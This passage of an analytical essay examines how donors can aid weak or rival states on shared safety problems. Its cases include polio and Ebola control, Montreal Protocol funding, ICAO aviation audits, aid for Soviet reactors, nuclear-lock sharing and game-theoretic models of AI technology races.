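| Pakistan | 31 | 6 by 5 October |

Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 48 cases in 2026 suggest roughly 10,000 infections.

Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 polio cases a year in the early 1990s. In 2026 it ran four nationwide vaccination campaigns that reached more than 45 million children, and it had six cases. Five were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province where militants have attacked vaccinators and the police who guard them. Some parents refuse the vaccine because of false rumours about it. The CIA made their suspicions worse in 2011 by using a sham hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden.

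In 2024, the Taliban stopped vaccinators in Afghanistan from going house to house, and later campaigns depended on parents bringing children to mosques and other fixed sites. Afghan officials blame the rise in cases on refugees returning from Pakistan. Returning families may well have carried the virus, but this explanation is probably incomplete, because Pakistan had far fewer cases than Afghanistan in 2026 and an imported virus spreads only where enough children are unvaccinated.

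More money would do little to remove either obstacle. Suppose militants or parents keep vaccinators away from a fifth of the children in a district. Doubling the budget would give the other children more doses, but coverage could not rise above 80 per cent. If the virus stops spreading only at 90 per cent, the extra spending would bring eradication no closer. The donor would first need whoever controls the district to let vaccinators in, and then need the parents to consent. Smallpox was easier in this respect, because one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection and every infected person had a visible rash.

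### Weakest-link or weaker-link

Polio eradication meets both tests for a strict weakest-link good, because fewer infections in Afghanistan and Pakistan would bring it closer and perfect vaccination everywhere else would not achieve it. Caparrós and Finus attribute the long delay in eradicating polio mainly to this dependence on the weakest contributors.

Surveillance for Ebola passes the first test but fails the second. Uganda's outbreak stopped at 20 cases, while neighbouring Congo had thousands. If only the least capable country mattered, Uganda's better laboratories and isolation wards would have been useless once Congo had missed the outbreak. During the West African epidemic, hundreds of European soldiers and aid workers served in the worst-affected countries, but the European Union confirmed only ten cases. These countries had a version of Brooks's inner wall, but it was imperfect.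 In October 2026, an infected traveller from Congo passed through Uganda and died in Kenya.

How well a rich country's defences at home work depends on the disease. People with Ebola generally infect others through direct contact after they fall ill, so an alert hospital can stop a chain of infection that began abroad. Hospitals are much less able to stop a virus that spreads through the air before people have symptoms. Surveillance for such a virus is closer to the strict weakest-link case that Caparrós and Finus describe, and a rich country has more reason to pay for detection elsewhere.

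The first warning of a new outbreak is a best-shot good, because other countries can act as soon as any one laboratory identifies the virus. Uganda confirmed its own case on 15 May, so the world would have learned about Bundibugyo virus that day even if the laboratory in Kinshasa had failed. A donor that cannot work in a war zone can still buy some protection by strengthening hospitals and laboratories in neighbouring countries. That protects people further away better than those in the war zone, where the virus may spread for months before a traveller carries it across the border.

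## Attaching conditions and telling inability from unwillingness

Pakistan's government cannot get polio vaccinators safely into every district, while Afghanistan's Taliban chose to stop house-to-house vaccination. Donors rarely see the reason for a failure so clearly. If a country reports an outbreak three weeks late, its laboratory may have lacked working equipment, or its ministry may have feared trade restrictions. Paying an unwilling recipient rewards it for failing, but punishing an unable one leaves it with even less to spend on the task.

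Scholars of international law have long disagreed about whether states break treaties more often because they are unable to comply or because they are unwilling. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states break treaties mostly because they lack capacity or because the wording is unclear, so other states should help them instead of punishing them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply without penalties mainly because most treaties ask them to do little more than they would have done anyway.

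### When penalties hit honest failure

Johannes Urpelainen's *Enforcement and Capacity Building in International Cooperation* (2010) includes both inability and unwillingness to comply in one model. A state knows whether it tried to comply, but other states see only whether it succeeded, and a state that tries may still fail because it lacks capacity. The other states can punish failure, build capacity beforehand, or do both.

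A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Trying costs the recipient c = 10 and succeeds with probability s. Not trying costs nothing and always fails. Every failure brings a penalty P. A recipient that tries loses c + (1 − s)P on average, and one that doesn't try loses P, so trying is worthwhile only if P is greater than c/s.

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Smallest penalty that makes trying worthwhile | Average penalty paid by a recipient that tries | Its total cost |
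|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Suppose that belonging to the agreement is worth 18 to the recipient and that, at its level of capacity, honest attempts succeed only half the time. No penalty would then both make it try and keep it in the agreement. A penalty large enough to make it try would also make it want to leave, because it would lose 20 by taking part. A smaller penalty, say 15, would keep it in the agreement but would not make it try.

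If the donor raises the success rate to 80 per cent, the same penalty of 15 becomes effective. Trying then costs the recipient 13 on average, which is less than the penalty of 15 for not trying and less than the agreement is worth to it. Capacity building and penalties are complements here. Without a penalty, a recipient that gains nothing itself from complying would save 10 by not trying, however capable the donor had made it.

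Capacity building also makes failures easier to interpret. If 70 per cent of recipients try and their attempts succeed half the time, 54 per cent of failures come from recipients that tried. If their attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, only 19 per cent of failures come from recipients that tried. A donor that has paid for the laboratory and trained its staff can be much more confident that a late report reflects unwillingness rather than inability.

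An easier test is whether a recipient meets requirements that need hardly any capacity, such as publishing data or letting inspectors in. A recipient that lacks only money will usually meet these at once, but a weak government may struggle even to get its own ministries to agree.

Conditions have a poor record in ordinary development aid. Jayaraman and Kanbur cite Burnside and Dollar's finding that aid raised growth in countries with good policies but did not usually lead other countries to adopt such policies. Donors had supposedly been attaching conditions to aid since at least the 1980s.

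### The Samaritan's dilemma

One reason for this record is that donors often keep paying when recipients break the conditions. In *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975), the economist James Buchanan described a helper who wants the recipient to make an effort but would rather help than refuse, even if the recipient makes none. A recipient who knows this has less reason to make the effort.

The dilemma appears in the earlier example, where the donor has 8.25, the recipient has 1.75 and both give the public good a weight of 2/3. Suppose the recipient's government could carry out a reform that adds 1 to the recipient's wealth but causes political trouble the government dislikes as much as losing half a unit. If the donor helps, its best gift is still 2.25 without the reform but falls to 1.65 with it. The table shows each party's utility.

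| | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient doesn't reform | Donor 2.87, recipient 2.12 | Donor 2.13, recipient 0.93 |
| Recipient reforms | Donor 3.16, recipient 2.06 | Donor 2.78, recipient 1.19 |

The donor does better by helping, whether or not the recipient reforms. A recipient that expects help does better without reforming, because the donor would give less after a reform, and the recipient would keep too little of the gain to justify the political trouble. The recipient would reform if it believed the donor would otherwise refuse to help, but refusing would reduce the donor's utility by about a quarter.

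Buchanan's Samaritan helps out of sympathy and might learn to be stricter. A donor that depends on a weakest-link good is protecting itself, so it can't solve the problem by caring less about the recipient. Weakness gives the recipient a bargaining advantage, because others will pay more to remove a weakness that could do them more damage.

A recipient can also exaggerate its weakness. Suppose it really has 2.75 but convinces the donor that it has 1.75. The donor gives 2.25 instead of 1.65 and sets its own contribution at 2.67. The recipient matches that and consumes the rest. The recipient ends up about 10 per cent better off than if it had told the truth, the donor ends up 9 per cent worse off, and the public good falls from 2.93 to 2.67.

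The donor in the table partly causes its own problem by cutting its gift when the recipient improves. If it fixed the gift at 2.25 in advance and kept to it, the recipient would keep the full benefit of the reform. The recipient's utility would be 2.38 with the reform and 2.12 without it, and the donor's would rise from 2.87 to 3.09. The donor would have to resist the temptation to save money by cutting the gift once the reform was complete.

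### Paying the extra cost of protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. It has a long record of paying poorer countries to meet their obligations, through a Multilateral Fund that dates from 1991. The treaty is not a case of helping the weakest link, however, because the ozone layer is a summation good, and a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes.

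The fund pays only "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory must soon replace a production line, which would normally cost $10 million. A line that uses safer chemicals costs $13 million but saves $1 million in running costs. The fund would pay $2 million. If it paid the full $13 million, the factory could spend the $10 million it had set aside on something else, which is the fungibility problem again.

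A carbon market set up under another treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, shows what can happen when payments far exceed costs. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. The market gave them credits for destroying it. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that factories could earn nearly twice as much from these credits as from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to keep producing the waste. Paying for the equipment and its operation would have cost less than €100 million, compared with about €4.7 billion for the credits.

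The Montreal Protocol backs its payments with trade restrictions. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. The threat is credible because the restrictions cost members little once most of the world has joined, and members' own producers gain from them.

Members that miss their targets get gentler treatment under the treaty. A committee asks the country for an explanation and a plan, and the members can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of its treaty rights. A developing country can also declare that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived, and the other members may not start proceedings against it until they have considered the claim. This gives an honest government a reason to report its difficulties early, and lets the other members check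 them.

In 1995, Russia announced that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. The treaty's members asked for more data, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and supported international funding to help it comply. Russia closed its CFC factories in 2000, several years late.

The world has now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The fund is only part of the reason, because industry also found affordable substitutes for many uses. The treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment also limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets. The fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 developing countries for $174.5 million in total, an average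 of about $1.9 million each.

Donors are now reducing their payments. The figures for 2024–2026 come from Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*.

| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | $526 million | $360 million |
| Money from earlier periods, interest and other sources | $439 million | $335 million |
| Total | $965 million | $695 million |

New contributions for 2027–2029 are well below the average for earlier three-year rounds, which IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) puts at about $500 million. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, and the agreed total covers 41 to 57 per cent of that. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the large amount of unspent money suggests that funding was not the only constraint. But if the panel is right,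 more countries will miss their targets because they cannot afford to meet them, and penalties will be harder to justify.

Governments report their own use of the chemicals, but scientists can check the reports against atmospheric measurements. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The measurements revealed illegal production but did not show whether officials had been unable to stop it or unwilling to look for it.

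Scientists have since found more HFC-23 in the air than countries' reported emissions would account for. In November 2026 the treaty's members responded by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking for more research. They also failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### Auditing governments before their airlines may fly

In aviation, measuring a government's weakness is separate from deciding whether to punish it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments can supervise their airlines, checking their laws, inspectors and licensing. It gives each government a percentage score and can warn other countries about a serious weakness. ICAO and richer states also train inspectors and help governments rewrite their rules.

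The United States and the European Union decide for themselves which airlines may use their airports. If US assessors find that a government's supervision of its airlines falls short of ICAO standards, those airlines may keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. The European Union can ban individual airlines or every airline that a government supervises.

| Country | Restriction began | Restriction ended |
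|---|---|---|
| India | US, January 2014 | April 2015 |
| Mexico | US, May 2021 | September 2023 |
| Thailand | US, December 2015 | April 2025 |
| Indonesia | EU, July 2007 | July 2009 for the first airlines, June 2018 for the last |

India's case looks more like delay than inability. Its cabinet approved the hiring of 75 more inspectors on 20 January 2014, after US assessors had raised concerns. India regained its full rating within 15 months. Thailand had to recheck its airlines' operating certificates and brought in British specialists to help. It satisfied ICAO by 2017 but did not regain its US rating until 2025.

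Indonesia shows how much a government can improve under pressure and with help. Its ICAO score rose from about 45 per cent in 2014 to about 80 per cent in 2017. Nobody can say how much the European Union's ban contributed, because Indonesian airlines were also growing quickly and wanted to fly abroad. The score measures supervision, not the safety of each flight. Four months after the European Union lifted its last restrictions, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people. Investigators faulted the aircraft's design, its maintenance and the crew.

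Flight restrictions avoid much of the Samaritan's dilemma because, like Brooks's inner wall, they protect the country that imposes them. The United States can restrict flights immediately, without knowing whether a government is unable or unwilling to supervise its airlines, since passengers face the same danger either way. It can use the audit to decide what help to offer.

The restrictions have little effect on governments whose airlines fly only at home or to less strict countries. They can also benefit competing airlines in the country that imposes them, which may lead the affected government to suspect protectionism. A published ICAO score makes that suspicion easier to check.

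### Western aid for Soviet-designed reactors

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid to make similar nuclear power stations safer and tried to get the most dangerous ones closed. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000), a review by the US Congress's audit office, put total aid at about $1.9 billion, including $545 million from the United States.

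At that time 59 Soviet-designed reactors were running. Donors worried most about 25 of them, because their operators could not bring them up to Western standards at a reasonable cost. These were 14 RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and 11 VVER-440/230s, an early pressurized-water design. The aid paid for training, safety equipment, assessments and stronger regulators, and was meant to reduce the danger only until the reactors closed.

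The early closure agreements were weak. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted $28 million of equipment and agreed to close four reactors by 1998, provided it had enough replacement electricity. It did not have enough, and all four were still running in 2000. In 1994 Lithuania agreed to stop one reactor by mid-1998 unless its safety authority granted a new licence, which it did. Russia never agreed to any closing dates.

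Donors had not offered enough to change these decisions. A 1993 study by the World Bank and others estimated that replacing the most dangerous reactors would cost about $21 billion, eleven times what donors had spent on safety by 1999. Lithuania got 83 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 1997, and each plant employed thousands of people. An official at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which managed some of the aid, told GAO that the bank's grants were too small to determine whether a country closed a reactor.

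Membership of the European Union was a much larger inducement. World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession* explains that the Union required Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia to close eight reactors before or soon after they joined, even though these countries had modified the reactors extensively. The last one closed at the end of 2009. The Union and other donors also helped with the costs. By the end of 2023, a fund for Bulgaria's four reactors had received more than €1.2 billion, according to the EBRD, the same European bank. That is about €300 million per reactor, whereas the 1993 agreement had offered $7 million.

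Even then, the closures were unpopular. World Nuclear News' *EU accession brings early reactor closures* reports that Bulgaria's energy minister wanted twice the promised compensation unless the country could reopen the closed reactors. The EU was in a stronger position because Bulgaria had shut the last two of them just before joining.

### Whether upgrades kept unsafe reactors running

GAO's 1994 review *Nuclear Safety* warned that aid without a commitment to close the reactors might encourage countries to keep using them. By 2000, safety experts from four European countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency were telling GAO that this had happened. In May 1999, Russia's economy minister thanked donors for helping to modernize the country's reactors, including those the donors wanted closed.

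US officials had tried to avoid this, and refused to replace a steam valve at one VVER-440/230 plant because the new valve might extend the plant's life. But safety is hard to separate from longer operation, since a regulator is more likely to renew a safer reactor's licence. Bankwatch, which campaigned against a later upgrade programme in Ukraine, quotes a manager at the state nuclear company as saying that the lives of its reactors could not be extended without the programme.

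An upgrade can be worthwhile even if it does prolong a reactor's life. Suppose a reactor has a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and would run for ten more years, which gives a total risk of about 2 per cent. An upgrade that halves the yearly risk reduces the total as long as it adds fewer than ten years. If it adds 15 years, the total rises to about 2.5 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

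Donors could not do this calculation for the real reactors because the plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data, so there was no baseline. The US programme counted what it had supplied, including training for more than 6,000 operators and seven simulators. Some governments used computer estimates of accident risk to argue that their reactors were now safe, although experts warned that the estimates were uncertain and easy to manipulate.

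Later events suggest that upgrades alone did not determine how long the reactors ran. Eight upgraded reactors closed when their governments wanted to join the European Union. In Russia, where closure brought no comparable reward, at least eight of the original 25 are still in service. World Nuclear News' *Smolensk's planned new units get environmental approval* (2026) lists three RBMKs at Smolensk, all with licences extended to 45 years. World Nuclear Association's *Russia* (2026) lists three more at Leningrad and Kursk with licences to 2030, and World Nuclear News' *Siting licence granted for new Kola nuclear power plant units* (2026) reports that two VVER-440/230s at Kola will run until Russia replaces them.

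Russia would probably have kept these reactors running without Western aid, because it needed the electricity and could pay for much of the modernization itself. Aid may have made the decision easier to defend, and some of it may have extended the reactors' operation by years. The stronger criticism is that donors paid for upgrades before they had secured closing dates or replacement electricity, so they had little left to withhold.

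### A checklist of conditions

The three programmes differ on five points that a donor can settle before paying.

| | Montreal Protocol | Aviation | Soviet-designed reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | Use of each chemical in set years | ICAO audit score | Almost none |
| What donors pay for | Extra cost of complying | Mainly training and advice | Upgrades, but little replacement power at first |
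| Inspection | National reports and air measurements | Visiting auditors | Safety reviews, often disputed |
| Penalty | Trade limits on outsiders, possible loss of treaty rights | Limits on flights | Little until talks on joining the EU |
| End date | Deadline for each chemical | Flight limits end when supervision meets the standard | Missed or absent until the EU set dates |

The baseline should come from years before the recipient knew that anyone would pay. In 2016, developing countries agreed to limit HFCs, but for most of them the baseline depends partly on how much they used in 2020–2022. Every extra tonne they used per year in that period raised their later allowance by a tonne.

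A donor that wants to pay only for extra costs can check past budgets, as with the health ministry's microscopes. It should then fix the payment in advance, because recalculating the amount every year gives recipients a reason to look poor.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often inspectors catch it. If a recipient saves $10 million by cheating and inspectors catch it a quarter of the time, the penalty must exceed $40 million. If they catch it 80 per cent of the time, the penalty need only exceed $12.5 million. Inspectors should not depend on the recipient for access or pay. Inspection is harder for software than for chemicals that anyone can measure in the air, and audits of AI developers have a much shorter history than ICAO's audits.

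Bankwatch's *Ukraine Nuclear Safety Upgrade Programme* (2016) alleges that Ukraine breached its loan conditions by extending the life of another reactor despite delays in upgrades. If so, inspections had achieved little without a usable penalty to back them.

A small penalty is often easier to carry out than a large one. In the Samaritan's dilemma above, refusing all help would reduce the donor's utility by 26 per cent. Cutting the gift by a tenth if the recipient doesn't reform would reduce it by only 0.3 per cent, because the donor was already nearly indifferent to the last part of the gift. The cut would lower the recipient's utility from 2.12 to 2.00, less than the 2.06 it would get by reforming, so the threat would make reform worthwhile. If the recipient disliked the reform much more, a cut this small would not be enough.

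Penalties should also avoid disrupting essential safety work where possible. A donor can delay money for new offices or vehicles without closing the laboratory that protects everyone. Before imposing a penalty, the donor should let the recipient show that it was unable to comply, and offer help with the specific obstacle. If the recipient fails again after getting that help, the donor has much better grounds for a penalty.

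An end date is believable only if the recipient can take over the work. The donor might pay all the running costs for two years, then 75, 50 and 25 per cent, on dates agreed at the start. If the recipient misses its first share, the donor finds out while still paying most of the bill. Some aid will have to continue because the task grows, as the Multilateral Fund's did when governments added HFCs to the treaty. The donor should then negotiate a new agreement with its own baseline and deadline, so that missing the old deadline does not automatically earn the recipient more money.

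## Helping a rival with safety without adding to its power

A better laboratory in a poor country's health ministry does not threaten the governments that paid for it, but a donor that helps a military or commercial rival can lose from the rival's success. Suppose the donor spends 3 on help that prevents accidents that would have done it 10 in damage. If the recipient is friendly, the donor gains 7. If the same help makes a rival stronger, and this does the donor a further 8 in damage, the donor loses 1 and should not help.

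The rival may itself refuse help because foreign experts could learn where its weapons are and how well they work, and foreign equipment could contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. The two states may therefore fail to agree on help that would prevent an accident, even when both want to prevent it.

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of such help, because an accidental or unauthorized launch by one side would be a disaster for both.

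### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons stationed in Europe. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a Soviet officer acting alone could also start a war.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with four other nuclear powers.

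| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of the PAL and how it worked in general | Designs and hardware |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Equipment, training and long scientific exchanges on protecting nuclear material | Its own warhead designs |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Methods of measuring, recording and guarding nuclear material | PALs |
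| Pakistan, after 2001 | Detectors, guards' equipment and training | PALs |

The Soviet case was the easiest. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. Some early PALs were little more than combination locks, so Soviet engineers could build their own once they knew the idea. They didn't have to show anyone a Soviet warhead or trust an American device.

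Later PALs sit deep inside the weapon, so an expert who helps design one has to know how the warhead works. Ding concludes that states can hand over simple devices fairly easily, but that complex ones depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. Passing it on takes long contact between scientists. American and Russian weapons laboratories had that contact, working together directly for more than ten years starting in 1992.

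Four cases are too few to establish that complexity made the difference. Russia also had less to learn than China, which had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. Sharing with a near-equal adds little to its power, so the United States might have been more generous to Russia than to China even if the technology had been equally simple in both cases.

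Pakistan illustrates the recipient's fears. In 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but had decided it could not legally share PALs. Pakistani officials suspected that American parts in their warheads might include a secret "kill switch". A recipient can avoid that danger by building the device itself from a description, as the Soviet Union could with the early locks, but this is much harder if the device needs foreign experts to make it work.

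### What the laboratory exchanges taught

China asked for PALs about twenty years before the debate over Pakistan. Siegfried Hecker, who from 1986 to 1997 directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gives the American side in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought back a request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy refused because it thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbade such help. That reason looks weak for China, which meets the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, but it was stronger for Pakistan, which does not.

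By 1994, Hecker and colleagues believed China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. They saw no sign of "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Hecker wanted to begin with ordinary science, build trust and eventually discuss the safety of the weapons.

The US government approved a narrower programme, limited to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides held a week-long demonstration in Beijing to show Chinese officials how to combine technologies for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

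The programme ended the next year. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs of advanced American warheads, and newspapers linked the theft to Los Alamos. American agencies then discouraged contact with China, which cut ties with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that they had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had used them to inform its own designs rather than copy American ones, and it advised against ending scientific contact.

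Efforts to revive the programme failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge wanted it to state that the earlier co-operation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but officials in George W. Bush's administration would accept "legal" and not "beneficial". Co-operation continued only with China's civilian institutes, where it led to better protection at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and later to a nuclear security training centre. Hecker believes that these improvements spread to the weapons complex, but after 1999 the Americans had no direct way to check.

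Both sides had used the visits to learn about each other. Agnew took rock samples from the test site home for Los Alamos to analyse. Three of the five Americans on a 1990 visit to the site were associated with intelligence work. A recipient can therefore have good reason to fear exposure, even when its guests also want to help.

According to Hecker, the Chinese were more interested in how Americans organized research than in particular secrets. They later rebuilt their weapons academy as a modern scientific laboratory on broadly American lines, with its own graduate school. This makes Ding's finding more troubling for a donor, because the long contact that passes on tacit knowledge about safety can also pass on tacit knowledge about running a good weapons laboratory, and it is hard to teach one without the other.

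Hecker still thinks the exchanges were right. China had built its first bombs after losing Soviet help, and it continued to modernize after losing American contact. It may now have about 600 warheads. Students and scientists returning from American universities probably taught it more about research than a few workshops on guarding nuclear material did. On this view, the United States gave up a way to learn about China's programme without slowing it much. Hecker has a stake in this defence, since he helped to create the exchanges and ran the laboratory that the Cox committee accused. But the growth of China's arsenal after 1999 supports the claim that ending contact did not stop the programme.

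Warhead safety was hard to separate from military power. China's last nuclear tests, in the 1990s, helped it develop warheads that were safer, smaller and lighter. One test in July 1996 demonstrated a less sensitive explosive, an important safety improvement. But smaller warheads also let a single missile carry several of them.

Official co-operation on nuclear security has since stopped. NTI (2026), a private organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that American and Chinese experts still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026, at the training centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

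### When safer technology raises the total risk

A device can change how a state uses a weapon even if it adds nothing to the weapon's power. A government that trusts its PALs may send more weapons to front-line units. Western upgrades to Soviet-designed reactors raised a similar worry, because they may have helped keep the reactors running. Economists call this risk compensation, which means that people act more boldly because a technology has become safer. It differs from moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will bear the losses.

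The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful new technology. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has the same fixed chance of rising by one level in each period. Each state then decides whether to wait or deploy the technology. At level 2, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better.

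The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster for both sides. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to each state, and losing is worth −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures enmity. Bitter enemies therefore regard losing as almost as bad as a disaster.

In their first worked case, the leader in capability is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Losing reduces a state's payoff by 0.3, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of advancing in each period. For a state at level 2, the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of failing harmlessly, while the most powerful version has a 5 per cent chance of failing harmlessly. The next table varies the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys the most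 powerful version it can build. The last column is calculated from the model's rules, assuming the least dangerous pattern of behaviour where the states could settle on more than one.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful if they draw level | 9.4% |
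| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 per cent makes a disaster more than four times as likely, because neither state thinks that version worth using at 22 per cent, but both use it immediately at 16. Further improvements reduce the total risk of disaster, since the states are already as reckless as they can be. But even when the version's own risk falls to 6 per cent, the total is higher than it was when that risk was 22 per cent.

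A donor could therefore hold back a small safety improvement until it has a much larger one to offer. It could also make the weaker version safer. In the first row, if the risk of that version fell from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster would fall from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent, even though the leader would start using it sooner.

Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major powers have held back from using them partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest improvement in reliability might remove that fear before the weapons are safe. The danger of risk compensation is smaller between bitter enemies, who may already be using their riskiest technology. In that case, safety improvements can reduce the total risk without changing anyone's behavior.

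### The laggard that might still win

A laggard in capability is most dangerous when it hates losing and still has some chance of winning. A second case, based on the figures Stafford and colleagues use, shows why. Both states use the same weak technology, which fails harmlessly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the most powerful version available at level 2. The leader understands the weak technology well, so each of its attempts has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 11 per cent for the laggard. Knowledge grows slowly, with a 1 per cent chance of advancing in each period.

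| Cost of losing (a disaster costs 1) | Chance of disaster if one state is ahead | Chance of disaster if both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

Each time the laggard deploys the technology, it has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. It waits when the penalty for losing is 0.5, because deploying is too dangerous, but deploys when the penalty is 0.9, because it will probably lose anyway and a disaster would be only slightly worse. If it caught up, it could use the same technology with a tenth of the risk.

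Helping this laggard catch up could therefore make both states safer. But the same help could do harm if the laggard started much further behind, because a state with almost no chance of winning tends to give up, and help might make it just capable enough to gamble. Helping the leader pull further ahead could also make the laggard give up. The model therefore supports opposite policies depending on how far behind the laggard is, which outsiders can seldom measure.

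Stafford and colleagues are cautious about such interventions and suggest that reducing enmity may be better. In their model, less enmity never increases the risk of disaster, whereas a safety improvement can. The main results still hold when accidents harm only the state that causes them, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when more than two states compete. However, the model leaves out the cost of research, and states in it cannot race harder by spending more.

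Through safety co-operation, each side also learns how advanced the other is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that states compete less when they discover a large gap between them, but may cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are nearly level.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, making capabilities public is generally less risky than leaving each state to know only its own. This does not hold in a highly decisive race, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In such a race, visits to a rival's laboratories might do harm by revealing its capabilities, even if nobody learned anything useful for building weapons. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has a larger influence on safety than the eventual winner.

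The two models differ on how a close race affects safety. In the second case above, a state that catches up becomes more careful because it can achieve the same performance more safely. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a close race gives states a reason to give up safety for a little more performance. A donor should find out which model better fits the actual race before helping a rival catch up.

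### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A donor may be able to offer a rival something in exchange for restraint, rather than only making it safer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another working paper, names this idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to check that they are not making weapons. In the paper's model, two states research AI, and the more capable one offers to share older discoveries if the other stops its own research.

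Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one that the laggard lacks, so the gap stays the same. The leader withholds only the final breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the agreement ends permanently and both go back to doing what suits them individually, which usually means racing.

In their worked case, the numbers are as follows.

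| Feature of the race | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of research per period | 1 |
| Chance of a discovery per period of research | 40% |
| Average harm to each state from one state's research accidents | 0.25 per period |
| Value of a discovery that only one state has | 0.9 per period |
| Value to each state of a discovery that both have | 0.45 per period |
| Chance that a discovery is the final breakthrough | 10% |
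| Gain to the winner afterwards | 1 per period |
| Loss to the loser afterwards | 4 per period |

Both states value a benefit in the next period at 95 per cent of the same benefit now. Sharing a discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a loss worth about 8.6 today. Losing the race instead of winning it lowers its payoff by 5 in every later period, a loss worth 95 when the race ends. A leader with a real chance of losing should therefore be willing to share a lot.

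| Leader's advantage in discoveries | Laggard prefers | Leader prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To race | The agreement | Race |
| 2 | The agreement | The agreement | Agreement |
| 3 or more | The agreement | To race | Race |

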